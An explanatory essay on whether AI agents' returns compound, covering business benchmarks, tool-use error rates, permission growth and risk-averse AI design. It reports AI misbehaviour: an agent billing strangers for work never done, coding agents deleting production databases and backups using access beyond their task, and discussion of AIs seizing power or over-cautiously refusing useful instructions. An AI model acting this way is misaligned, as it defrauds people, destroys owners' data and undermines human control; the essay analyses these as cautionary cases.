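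A lender comes much closer to meeting all six conditions, because its product is money. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the agent manages the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The firm starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers who owe an average of $10,000 each. If it can find new borrowers as reliable as its existing ones, it can lend out its profits at the same rate of return, and its loans will grow exponentially.

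Even then, most of the risk may be too small to matter. Suppose each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting in a year, independently of the others, and that a default loses the whole loan. The firm should expect to lose 250 loans, give or take about 15. That variation is $150,000, or 0.3% of the $50 million the firm has lent, and causes almost no volatility drag. A recession that doubled the default rate would lose another $2.5 million, or 5% of the amount lent, all at once. The simulation includes recessions, so the agent should set its stake by how much it would lose in one rather than by the risk on a single loan.

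### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that pays its own computing bills can also reinvest by spending its earnings on more computing to do more work. Its compute budget is then its stock, and it would compound if customers always had more work to offer at the same price.

Suppose a freelance agent starts with $300. Each job costs it $3 in computing, and a customer pays $4 if the work is good enough, which happens 80% of the time. The agent gains a third of its stake or loses all of it, so the Kelly fraction is 0.8 − 0.2/(1/3) = 20%. A single job risks only 1% of the starting budget and exceeds the Kelly stake only if the budget falls below $15, so until then the agent should accept every job it can get. But if one customer commissions 100 jobs at once and will pay for either all of them or none, the agent is staking its whole budget on one outcome.

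The available figures suggest that extra spending on computing has rapidly diminishing returns. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year of *Vending-Bench 2* costs $104 in fees to the model's developer with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra costs nearly eight times as much and makes about 8% more profit. In *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimated bill was about 80 times that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its profit was 2.9 times as large. These comparisons use different models, so they don't show what one model would gain from a larger budget. But both tests fix the number of machines, and customer demand limits sales however much computing the agent uses.

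An agent that earned $14,000 a year from a simulated vending machine could easily pay $104 for computing, but agents have done much worse with real customers. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* described what happened when seven leading models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing. Together they had spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 of computing, which Bottleneck Labs paid for.

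The computing bill averaged $400 per agent, more than each agent's starting money. If the agents had had to pay it themselves, a typical one would have run out of money in about two days. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, which saved on computing. One agent, running Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

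An agent in this position has no edge. It has to find something that people will pay for, and changing how much it bets will not solve that problem.

### Businesses with real money

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Three models each started five real online businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses opened on 30 November and had to operate without human help. All 15 lost money, even before computing costs.

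| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Advertising is one of the few expenses in these tests that can grow with the business's money, because twice the money can buy twice as many advertisements. If each dollar of advertising brought in more than a dollar, an agent could compound its profits by reinvesting them until it ran out of people searching for its product.

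None of the agents reached that point. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711, earning back 41 cents per dollar. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in around $1,640, still slightly less than the businesses spent.

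Astra lost the least because it did the least. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' comment that Astra's decision to do nothing was based more on pessimism than on data. Going by Fable's returns, doing nothing was still the better choice over 77 hours. Over several months it might not be, because a new business's first advertisements also show the agent what sells.

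Physical shops run for longer but have less room to grow. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and was told it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its only customers were the people in that office, which limited how much the business could grow.

Andon Labs has since opened a full shop in the same city, run by an AI agent called Luna. According to *World's first AI store manager*, a podcast episode from September 2026, Luna received $100,000, signed a lease and hired staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a reporter's account from the same month, which describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. Rent and wages are the same whether the agent has $100,000 left or $10,000, so these losses are also additive, though they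 could still end the business.

Some losses grow with what an agent holds, even when its income doesn't. Someone who can manipulate an agent can take whatever it controls. A Slashdot post describes an earlier AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away its entire inventory.

Suppose the agent in the two-phase example has a 1% chance each week of losing everything it holds. In week 24, with $29,700 in the account, its expected loss is $297 a week, about a fifth of its profit. By the end of the year, the expected loss approaches $700 a week, nearly half of its profit. The business needs only about $3,600 to run at full capacity. If the principal withdraws everything above that each week, the expected loss of cash falls to about $36 a week, without reducing sales or requiring the agent to trade more cautiously.

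## Does repeated tool use compound?

Most AI agents write code, search the web and fill in forms rather than manage a bankroll or a shop. They may call software tools hundreds of times before they finish a task. When people say that errors in such work compound, as they often do, they usually mean that a long task will probably fail even if each step is reliable. That is true, but the Kelly argument is about compounding returns rather than probabilities.

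### A product of probabilities

Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right, and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task 0.99^100, or 37%, of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula, in which an agent with step accuracy *p* can complete about ln *s*/ln *p* steps with a success rate of *s*. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

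The success probabilities of an agent's steps multiply, as do the growth factors in the coin game. In the coin game, the product is the player's stock, which determines how much the next toss can win or lose. A 37% chance of finishing a task is not a stock that the agent can stake on the next task.

Expected value already includes the product of the steps' probabilities, so the agent in the following example can decide whether to check its work without calculating a growth rate. Suppose a customer pays $10 if all 100 steps are right and nothing otherwise, and each step costs a cent. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent expects to make $3.66 − $1 = $2.66. If spending two more cents a step on checks would raise its accuracy to 99.9%, it should check, because its expected profit would rise to $9.05 − $3 = $6.05. If it were already 99.9% accurate and could reach 99.99% for the same price, it should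 not check, because its expected profit would fall from $8.05 to $6.90.

Repetition also adds no reason for caution. A failed run stays failed, but the next customer's task starts afresh, so each run is a separate episode. Over 1,000 runs at 99% accuracy, the agent succeeds about 366 times, give or take 15, and its average profit per run converges on $2.66. The profit per run is ergodic, like the dollar gains in the additive coin game.

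The evaluation organisation METR makes a similar distinction when deciding what counts as a long task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that solves each problem 99% of the time will solve about 990. Its chance of solving all 1,000 is 0.004%, but this matters only if 999 correct answers are worth nothing.

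### Do agents fail at a steady rate?

To calculate an expected value, the agent's principal needs to know how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure that most research on this question uses, the *50% time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues timed human experts on each task, then estimated the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is therefore measured in human working time, not in how long the agent can run.

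The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of their results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is its 50% time horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and doubling the length of any task squares the success rate.

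The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit was worse for GPT-5. METR's figures, as tdo (2025) quotes them in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, which the model predicts should be 44 minutes.

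Ord has since given up the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data added a parameter *k* that lets the hazard change with task length, so that

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*).

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) reported estimates of *k* that were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. The table shows how much *k* affects the success rate.

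| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | *k* = 0.6 (AI agents) | *k* = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last row agrees with an observation in Ord's first paper. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but that is its prediction for six.)

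A falling hazard doesn't prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. As Ord noted in 2025, the same pattern appears if some tasks are easier than others, because the longest tasks that an agent completes are mostly ones that suit it. METR's data support this explanation. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. If the tasks instead divide into thirds like this, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, at least one of three attempts succeeds on only 62.5% of tasks.

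Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of half-hour ones. In some other fields, task length may be only weakly related to difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis any benchmark where, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A constant hazard would triple those odds between the 50% horizon and twice that length. On METR's original tasks, the average factor was about 1.8.

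The choice of curve can determine whether a task is worth attempting. The Effective Altruism Forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* uses the half-life model to argue that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while a human's rises only in proportion to it. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and costs $1 for each hour the task would take a person, who charges $50 an hour. If failures are obvious and attempts are independent, an eight-hour task costs the agent $2,048 per success under a constant hazard, against $400 for the person. With *k* = 0.6, the agent's cost falls to about $89. This difference matters a great deal to the principal, but it comes entirely from the inputs to an expected value.

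Horizons have since grown much longer. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account from 20 November, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A 50% horizon of 16 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes under a constant hazard, or about 50 seconds with *k* = 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move even the 50% horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would barely affect how fast they grow. A principal who needs 99% reliability should measure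 it on the actual work.

### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes within single runs, where each step is equally hard. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

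Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Qwen3 with this "thinking" mode on was as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of mistakes as after a correct one.

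These rising error rates are compatible with Ord's falling hazard because Sinha and colleagues followed identical steps within one run, while the time-horizon data come from comparing short and long tasks that differ in many ways besides length.

It is fair to say that errors compound here, since each makes the next more likely. But the result is a lower chance of success, not a stock that the agent can stake. Smaller "bets" would not help, but deleting the history did, because it made each turn more like a fresh episode.

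The experiment also shows that an error can last without growing. If a model adds 30 too many on turn five and makes no other mistakes, its total is still 30 too high on turn 100. By contrast, a loss in the compounding coin game shrinks every later gain.

Newer reasoning models soon did much better than the models that originally failed. When Sinha and colleagues asked two 2025 models to add up as many numbers as possible in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, that would be about one error per 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one per 1,900 for Claude.

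### What changes when the agent can undo a step

The arithmetic so far assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. If an agent with 99% step accuracy catches and fixes 90% of its errors, only about one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Ord reads the half-life pattern as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest self-correction as a way for agents to complete longer tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

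Being able to undo changes matters even more when returns really are multiplicative. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program, and each change multiplies the program's speed. The speed is a stock, because each change acts on the speed left by the earlier ones. If the agent had to keep every change, and each was equally likely to multiply the speed by 1.5 or 0.6, this would be the compounding coin game, and the program would slow down by about 5% per change. But the agent can time the program after each change and restore the previous version if the program has become slower. The factors are then 1.5 and 1, and speed grows by √1.5 − 1, or about 22%, per attempt.

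The table compares three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Growth per attempt if the agent keeps everything | Growth per attempt if it discards bad changes |
|---|---|---|
| ×1.05 or ×0.97, equally likely | +0.9% | +2.5% |
| ×1.5 or ×0.6, equally likely | −5.1% | +22% |
| ×3 one time in five, otherwise the program stops working | −100% | +25% |

The mildest change is best when the agent must keep every result, but the most volatile is best when it can discard failures, even though that change would make the program 40% slower on average. Discarding a failure limits the agent's loss to the resources spent on the attempt, so a wider spread of outcomes only adds larger gains. If the logarithm of the speed-up is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, discarding bad changes gives an average logarithmic gain of about 0.4σ per attempt. Volatility therefore increases growth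 here, whereas it reduces growth when losses are permanent, so an agent that applied Kelly's caution to this task would make much less progress.

The test doesn't have to be perfect. In the middle row, speed still grows if the agent misses up to 79% of the bad changes, as long as it never rejects a good one. But only variation in the changes' real effects helps, not noise in the timings. If the timings are so noisy that the agent can't tell a faster program from a slower one, it keeps changes almost at random, and the drag returns. Each attempt also uses resources, and no program can keep getting faster forever. The advantage disappears when a step can't be reversed, such as sending an email or deleting a customer database.

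### Token and money budgets

Some agents carry something from one tool call to the next, most often a budget. Language models process text in short chunks called tokens, and developers charge by the token, so a principal may limit an agent's tokens or its spending. Whether repeated tool use compounds depends on whether the next call's costs and benefits grow with the remaining budget.

Repeated tool use does not compound in *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents spend money on tools. It has 304 tasks, most of them questions to research, in which every action has a price. A local keyword search costs 18 units, a broader web search 70, a deep-research tool 260 and a call to a human 520. An agent can look at one document for 22 units whether it has 100 units left or 10,000, and the document is just as informative either way. Each action therefore subtracts a fixed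 amount from the budget instead of multiplying it.

The scoring rule that Wu and colleagues propose looks a little like Kelly's. A correct answer earns a reward minus a charge for what the agent spent, a wrong answer incurs only the charge, and any overspending has a utility of minus infinity, which is also the logarithm of an empty bankroll. But the agent knows the prices in advance, so it can rule out overspending by checking its balance before each call, without limiting its spending to some fraction of what remains.

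Limiting each call to a fraction of the remaining budget would do harm. One task, with a budget of 480 units, asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album mentions. The answer requires the deep-research tool, which uses 260 units per call, and a scripted agent that used it answered correctly for 322 units in total. An agent that never spent more than a quarter of its remaining budget on one call would need at least 1,040 units to use the tool. GPT-5.4 had no such rule, but it spent 228 units on smaller searches and gave up with 252 left, too few to use the tool.

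Across all the tasks, the agents that paid these prices answered correctly and within budget only 4% to 24% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro overspent on 99% of the questions that a cheap search could answer, while GPT-5.4 never used deep research on the 115 questions that required it. When Wu and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's budget from below the price of escalating to above it, it went from escalating on 0% of tasks to 3%. An instruction to spend more carefully might have helped Gemini, but it would have made GPT-5.4 worse.

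The total cost of many tasks also becomes more predictable, relative to its size, as the number of tasks grows. Suppose an agent has to do 100 independent jobs, each costing $1 on average with a standard deviation of $1. The total averages $100 with a standard deviation of $10, so a budget of $120 is enough about 98% of the time. For 10,000 jobs, the total averages $10,000 with a standard deviation of $100, so a reserve of 2% gives the same safety. In the compounding coin game, by contrast, the results spread further apart relative to the average as the number of rounds grows.

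An agent that buys computing with its own earnings can be different, since having more money may let it take on more work. Even then, repeated failures mostly just add to its costs. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say an agent can fund itself if its expected revenue covers its operating costs, and they count failures and retries among those costs, along with server rental and transaction fees.

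### Damaged files and memory

An agent's mistakes can also outlast the task where it made them. Many agents keep notes for later use, and some edit their own tools or instructions. Qu and colleagues warn that small early inaccuracies can spread through later steps, and that an agent's updates to its own memory can make it worse at things it used to do well.

Whether a saved error compounds depends on whether earlier losses change the size of later ones. If an agent saves the wrong tax rate and then issues 200 invoices that are each $3 too low, it loses $600. The loss grows until someone corrects the rate, but it is additive, because each invoice adds $3 however many came before.

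Damage is worse when it spreads, as it can when an agent copies from its old files to write new ones. If each corrupted file produces another about once every 20 hours, one corrupted file becomes about 150 on average after 100 hours, whereas a check every ten hours would usually find only one or two. This damage compounds, in the sense that it grows in proportion to itself. But it grows at the same rate whether the agent's next step is large or small, so using the Kelly criterion to choose the step size would not slow it. Expected value alone justifies frequent checks, because the expected damage grows exponentially.

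Changes to the agent's own tools come closest to the coin game. If each edit is equally likely to multiply an agent's success rate by 1.1 or by 0.9, and the agent keeps every edit, the average success rate across agents doesn't change early on. But a good edit and a bad one together lower an agent's rate by 1%, so after 20 edits the typical agent would be about 10% worse. Gains are also limited, because an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time would reach 100% after two or three good edits. All of this assumes that the agent can't undo an edit. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that tests each update before using it, watches the results and restores the old version if they get worse, which would keep most bad edits from lowering the success rate for long.

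### Permissions that grow with success

Trust is the one thing on this list that can compound in Kelly's full sense. As an agent's record improves, a principal may let it handle larger purchases or change more important systems. Suppose an agent can spend up to $1,000 on a task without approval. Each success on a task of the maximum size raises the limit by 10%, and each failure halves it. The limit is a stock that carries over from one task to the next, and the size of the next task scales with it.

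If the agent succeeds 86% of the time, its expected limit grows by 1.6% per task, since 0.86 × 1.1 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 1.016. But the time-average growth rate is 0.86 ln 1.1 + 0.14 ln 0.5, or about −1.5% per task. After 100 tasks of the maximum size, the average limit is about $4,900 and the median about $220. The expected limit grows while the time-average growth rate is negative whenever the agent's success rate is between 83.3% and 87.9%.

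If smaller tasks change the limit proportionately less, the agent can choose its stake by choosing the size of its tasks. The Kelly fraction is 0.86/0.5 − 0.14/0.1 = 32%, so it should take tasks worth about a third of its limit. A success then raises the limit by 3.2% and a failure lowers it by 16%, and after 100 tasks the median limit is about $1,310. This is the right policy for an agent that aims to grow its authority over the long run. A principal probably cares more about the work, and may not want an agent to pursue authority at all.

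The principal also chooses the rule, and a small change can remove the compounding. If each success adds $100 to the limit and each failure subtracts $500, the limit becomes a running total that rises by an average of $16 per task whatever its current size, as long as it stays above zero. If there are only a few levels of permission, such as reading, then editing, then publishing files, a successful agent soon reaches the top level and can gain no further access.

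## What else can justify caution when returns do not compound?

An agent whose returns don't compound can still go bankrupt, as in several of the simulated businesses, so it may have good reason to be cautious. An ordinary expected-value calculation already accounts for this risk, as long as it counts all the future earnings the agent would lose by going bankrupt.

### The delivery robot

The delivery robot described by Baumann and colleagues earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The short route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where somebody wrecks the robot on average once in a hundred trips. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. The short route earns an average of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points a trip, and the safe route earns 80.

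The short route looks better on per-trip averages, but these leave out the deliveries that a wrecked robot will never make. A robot that always takes the short route completes 99 trips on average, for an expected lifetime total of 99 × 90 = 8,910 points. The safe route earns four points a step for as long as the robot runs, and its expected total overtakes the short route's after about 1,900 steps.

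The mistake was to average over single trips, and taking the expected value over a longer horizon avoids it. A longer horizon doesn't help in the compounding coin game, because the expected stock at full stakes keeps growing even though almost every player loses.

Both games are non-ergodic, but in different ways. On the first trip, the average across many short-route robots is 89.1 points, while any one robot's average over an endless run is zero. The average across robots falls to about 0.6 points by the 500th trip, because fewer of them are still working. Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker property, *asymptotic ergodicity*, which requires the two averages to agree only in the long run. The short route has this property because both averages go to zero.

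This affects which training methods can help. Average-reward reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its expected reward per step over an endless run. Baumann and colleagues point out that such an agent would still stake everything in the coin game. But the method gives the right answer for the robot, because the safe route averages four points a step and the short route averages zero.

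If the robot will run for a limited time, the best policy is to take the safe route until about 800 steps remain and then switch to the short one. By then, the robot's future earnings are too small to justify the slower route.

| Time steps available | Short route only | Safe route only | Safe route, then short for the last 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 850 | 400 | 850 |
| 800 | 4,920 | 3,200 | 4,920 |
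| 1,900 | 7,590 | 7,600 | 9,320 |
| 5,000 | 8,850 | 20,000 | 21,720 |

A rule that considered only the long-run average would keep the robot on the safe route to the end, giving up about 1,700 points.

Training can also make an agent too reckless about final losses. Designers usually apply a *discount factor*, a number slightly below one that reduces the weight of a reward for every step of delay. With the common value of 0.99, the short route is worth about 770 points and the safe route about 360, because the agent gives almost no weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away. The safe route is worth more only if the discount factor is above about 0.9992. Designers who want the robot to last can raise the discount factor, without using a logarithm.

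### What if the owner can replace the robot?

Suppose the owner can buy a new robot for *C* points, and it arrives at once. Each short trip then earns 89.1 − 0.01*C* points on average, and it takes half as long as a safe trip, which earns 80. The short route is better if

89.1 − 0.01*C* > 40,

or if a new robot costs less than 4,910 points. At a price of 2,000, the short route earns about 6.9 points a step for ever, compared with four on the safe route. Wrecking a robot every hundred trips or so is then simply a running cost. The rewards are also ergodic again, because no loss is final.

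If a new robot takes *D* steps to arrive, the owner also loses the four points a step that a robot on the safe route would have earned in that time, so the condition becomes *C* + 4*D* < 4,910. Even if the new robot is free, the condition fails when it takes more than about 1,230 steps to arrive.

### Reserves against going broke

Holding money in reserve can also make permanent ruin less likely. An example is the additive coin game, in which heads pays $50 and tails costs $40, with the added rule that a player whose money falls to zero or below must leave for good.

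The chance of ever going broke depends on a number θ that satisfies

½e^(−50θ) + ½e^(40θ) = 1.

The solution is θ ≈ 0.00498. With this θ, the quantity e^(−θ × stock) stays the same on average from one toss to the next. It is at least one when the player goes broke, and it shrinks towards zero if the player keeps getting richer. The chance of going broke therefore can't exceed the quantity's starting value, which is 61% for a player with $100 and 0.7% for one with $1,000. The exact chances are slightly lower because the last loss often takes the player below zero.

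| Starting stock | Chance of ever going broke |
|---|---|
| $100 | 57% |
| $200 | 35% |
| $500 | 8% |
| $1,000 | 0.6% |

Every extra $139 or so halves the risk. A Kelly bettor stakes the same fraction at every level of wealth, but in this game a player with $1,000 can almost ignore the danger. (This holds only because the player has an edge. Without one, the player is certain to go broke eventually, whatever the reserves.)

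How cautious the player should be to maximise expected winnings also depends on how long the game lasts. A player with $100 and 10,000 rounds ahead expects to win about $22,000 by always making full bets. Making half-size bets until the stock reaches $500, and full bets after that, raises the expected winnings to about $30,000. The smaller bets cost a few hundred dollars in slower earnings but raise the chance of surviving from 43% to about 61%. If the game lasts only 100 rounds, the player has less future income to protect, and full bets from the start are better, winning roughly $270 on average compared with about $220 for the cautious plan.

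### Who can restore a deleted database?

A software agent is much easier to replace than a robot because its owner can restart it for almost nothing, but its work may be harder to replace. In 2026, several companies and developers lost databases because of mistakes by AI coding agents, and the damage depended largely on who still had a copy.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes one such loss. In February he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a record of what exists. Grigorev had left this record on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of everything. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Without his noticing, it loaded an older record that listed the live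 infrastructure of his online courses, then ran a command that destroyed everything on the list. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups.

AWS had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Without the copy, he would have permanently lost the records of older courses. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

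In April, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in a similar way. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used a single command to delete the data and the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage. According to Railway, which hosted the database, nobody had told the agent to delete anything (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a password-like token on the user's machine that gave it access to the whole account.

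PocketOS first heard that its data was gone for good, but Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored it, apparently in full. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. But in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who lost a database in the same month, that the same deletion command was immediate and permanent.

A third agent did lasting damage. Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to a Russian news report from July (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

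Expected value alone justifies care in all these cases. Suppose an agent is 99% sure it is deleting a duplicate, and a ten-minute check would cost $20. If a mistake would destroy data worth $50,000, skipping the check has an expected cost of $500, so the agent should check. If someone could restore the data for $500, the expected cost is only $5, and the agent can skip the check.

The same reasoning applies to the owner's setup decisions. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month. If the data was worth $50,000, an extra 0.24% annual risk of losing it would cancel out even the $10 monthly saving.

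Backups help only if they can survive whatever destroys the original. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database in a given year, and an independent backup fails 5% of the time, the chance of permanent loss is 0.05%. If the command that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the chance is still 1%.

Both Grigorev and Railway have since made such mistakes less damaging. Grigorev keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and an automatic process builds a working database from the latest backup every night and checks that it can be read. He also runs Terraform commands himself now. Railway has made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already were. These measures protect the data even when the agent is confident and wrong, whereas telling an agent to be more careful helps only if it realises that it might be wrong.

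### Making AI systems cautious about their own resources

A designer can also have reason to want caution when returns don't compound and no loss is final. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious about their own money and computing power, to protect people if a system turns out to have harmful goals. A cautious enough system should prefer a modest but likely payment for cooperating over a risky attempt to seize power.

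Forethought recommends a particular utility function,

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how cautious it is. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. Forethought's main example uses α = 0.01, with wealth in dollars.

Suppose such a system has no wealth and sees a 50% chance of taking over the world and a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. Attempting a takeover has an expected utility of at most 0.5, however much the system would gain. A promised payment of *x* dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches about 394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI with logarithmic utility would need a larger payment for a larger takeover prize, because its utility has no upper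 limit.

The two functions also differ in how caution changes with wealth. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies every e^(−α*w*) by the same factor, so it never changes which gamble a CARA agent prefers. In the compounding coin game, the agent's best stake is ln 1.25/(0.9α), or about $25, whatever its wealth.

| Stock | Best stake with logarithmic utility | Best stake with CARA, α = 0.01 |
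|---|---|---|
| $50 | $12.50 | $25 |
| $100 | $25 | $25 |
| $1,000 | $250 | $25 |
| $1 million | $250,000 | $25 |

The two agents behave almost identically at $100. The CARA agent takes more risk than the other agent below that level and less above it. Its stake never grows, so it earns about $1.24 a round at any level of wealth. Its returns are therefore additive even in a game that allows compounding. Forethought wants this property because an AI that took more risk as it grew richer might eventually risk a rebellion.

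This kind of caution can contradict the ergodicity argument. For example, an agent might be offered an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, repeated 10,000 times, with losses payable at the end. The average total gain is $50,000, and the chance of losing money overall is about one in a million. Because the returns are additive, the agent should accept according to the ergodicity argument. But a CARA agent with α = 0.01 refuses a single bet and so, as Samuelson showed in 1963, also refuses the whole series. An owner who wanted the agent to trade profitably would not give it this utility function.

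Forethought's answer is that the AI should be cautious only about its own pay. Its employer can then set the pay so that the AI is risk-neutral about the firm's profits, much as hedge funds use bonuses to encourage cautious traders to take risks. For example, suppose the AI starts with nothing and earns about $60 for a $500 profit and $230 for a $1,000 profit. These payments have utilities of 0.45 and 0.9, so the AI values a certain $500 profit exactly as much as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing.

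The proposal has other drawbacks, many of which Forethought acknowledges. If α were above about 0.07, an AI would be so cautious that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Training for caution might also bring out other traits, such as timidity. And a cautious AI that cared about human welfare might refuse useful instructions because they slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

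The protection fails if the AI is more confident of winning a rebellion than of getting paid. Caution learned from small gambles also may not carry over to a real chance of taking power. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but concedes that a huge gap would remain.

Current models are much less cautious than an agent with Forethought's example utility function, which would give up almost all of a gamble's expected value by preferring a certain $70 to an even chance of $20 million. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes, and about 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at the highest stakes.

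*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains open models towards that function, using twelve versions of a description of a risk-averse character. Its tests cover medium, high and astronomical stakes, and one set checks for excessive caution. They also measure whether the training changes how models gamble with computing time, human lives and a user's money, where the same caution could do harm.

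## What changes when many copies run at once or the money is someone else's?

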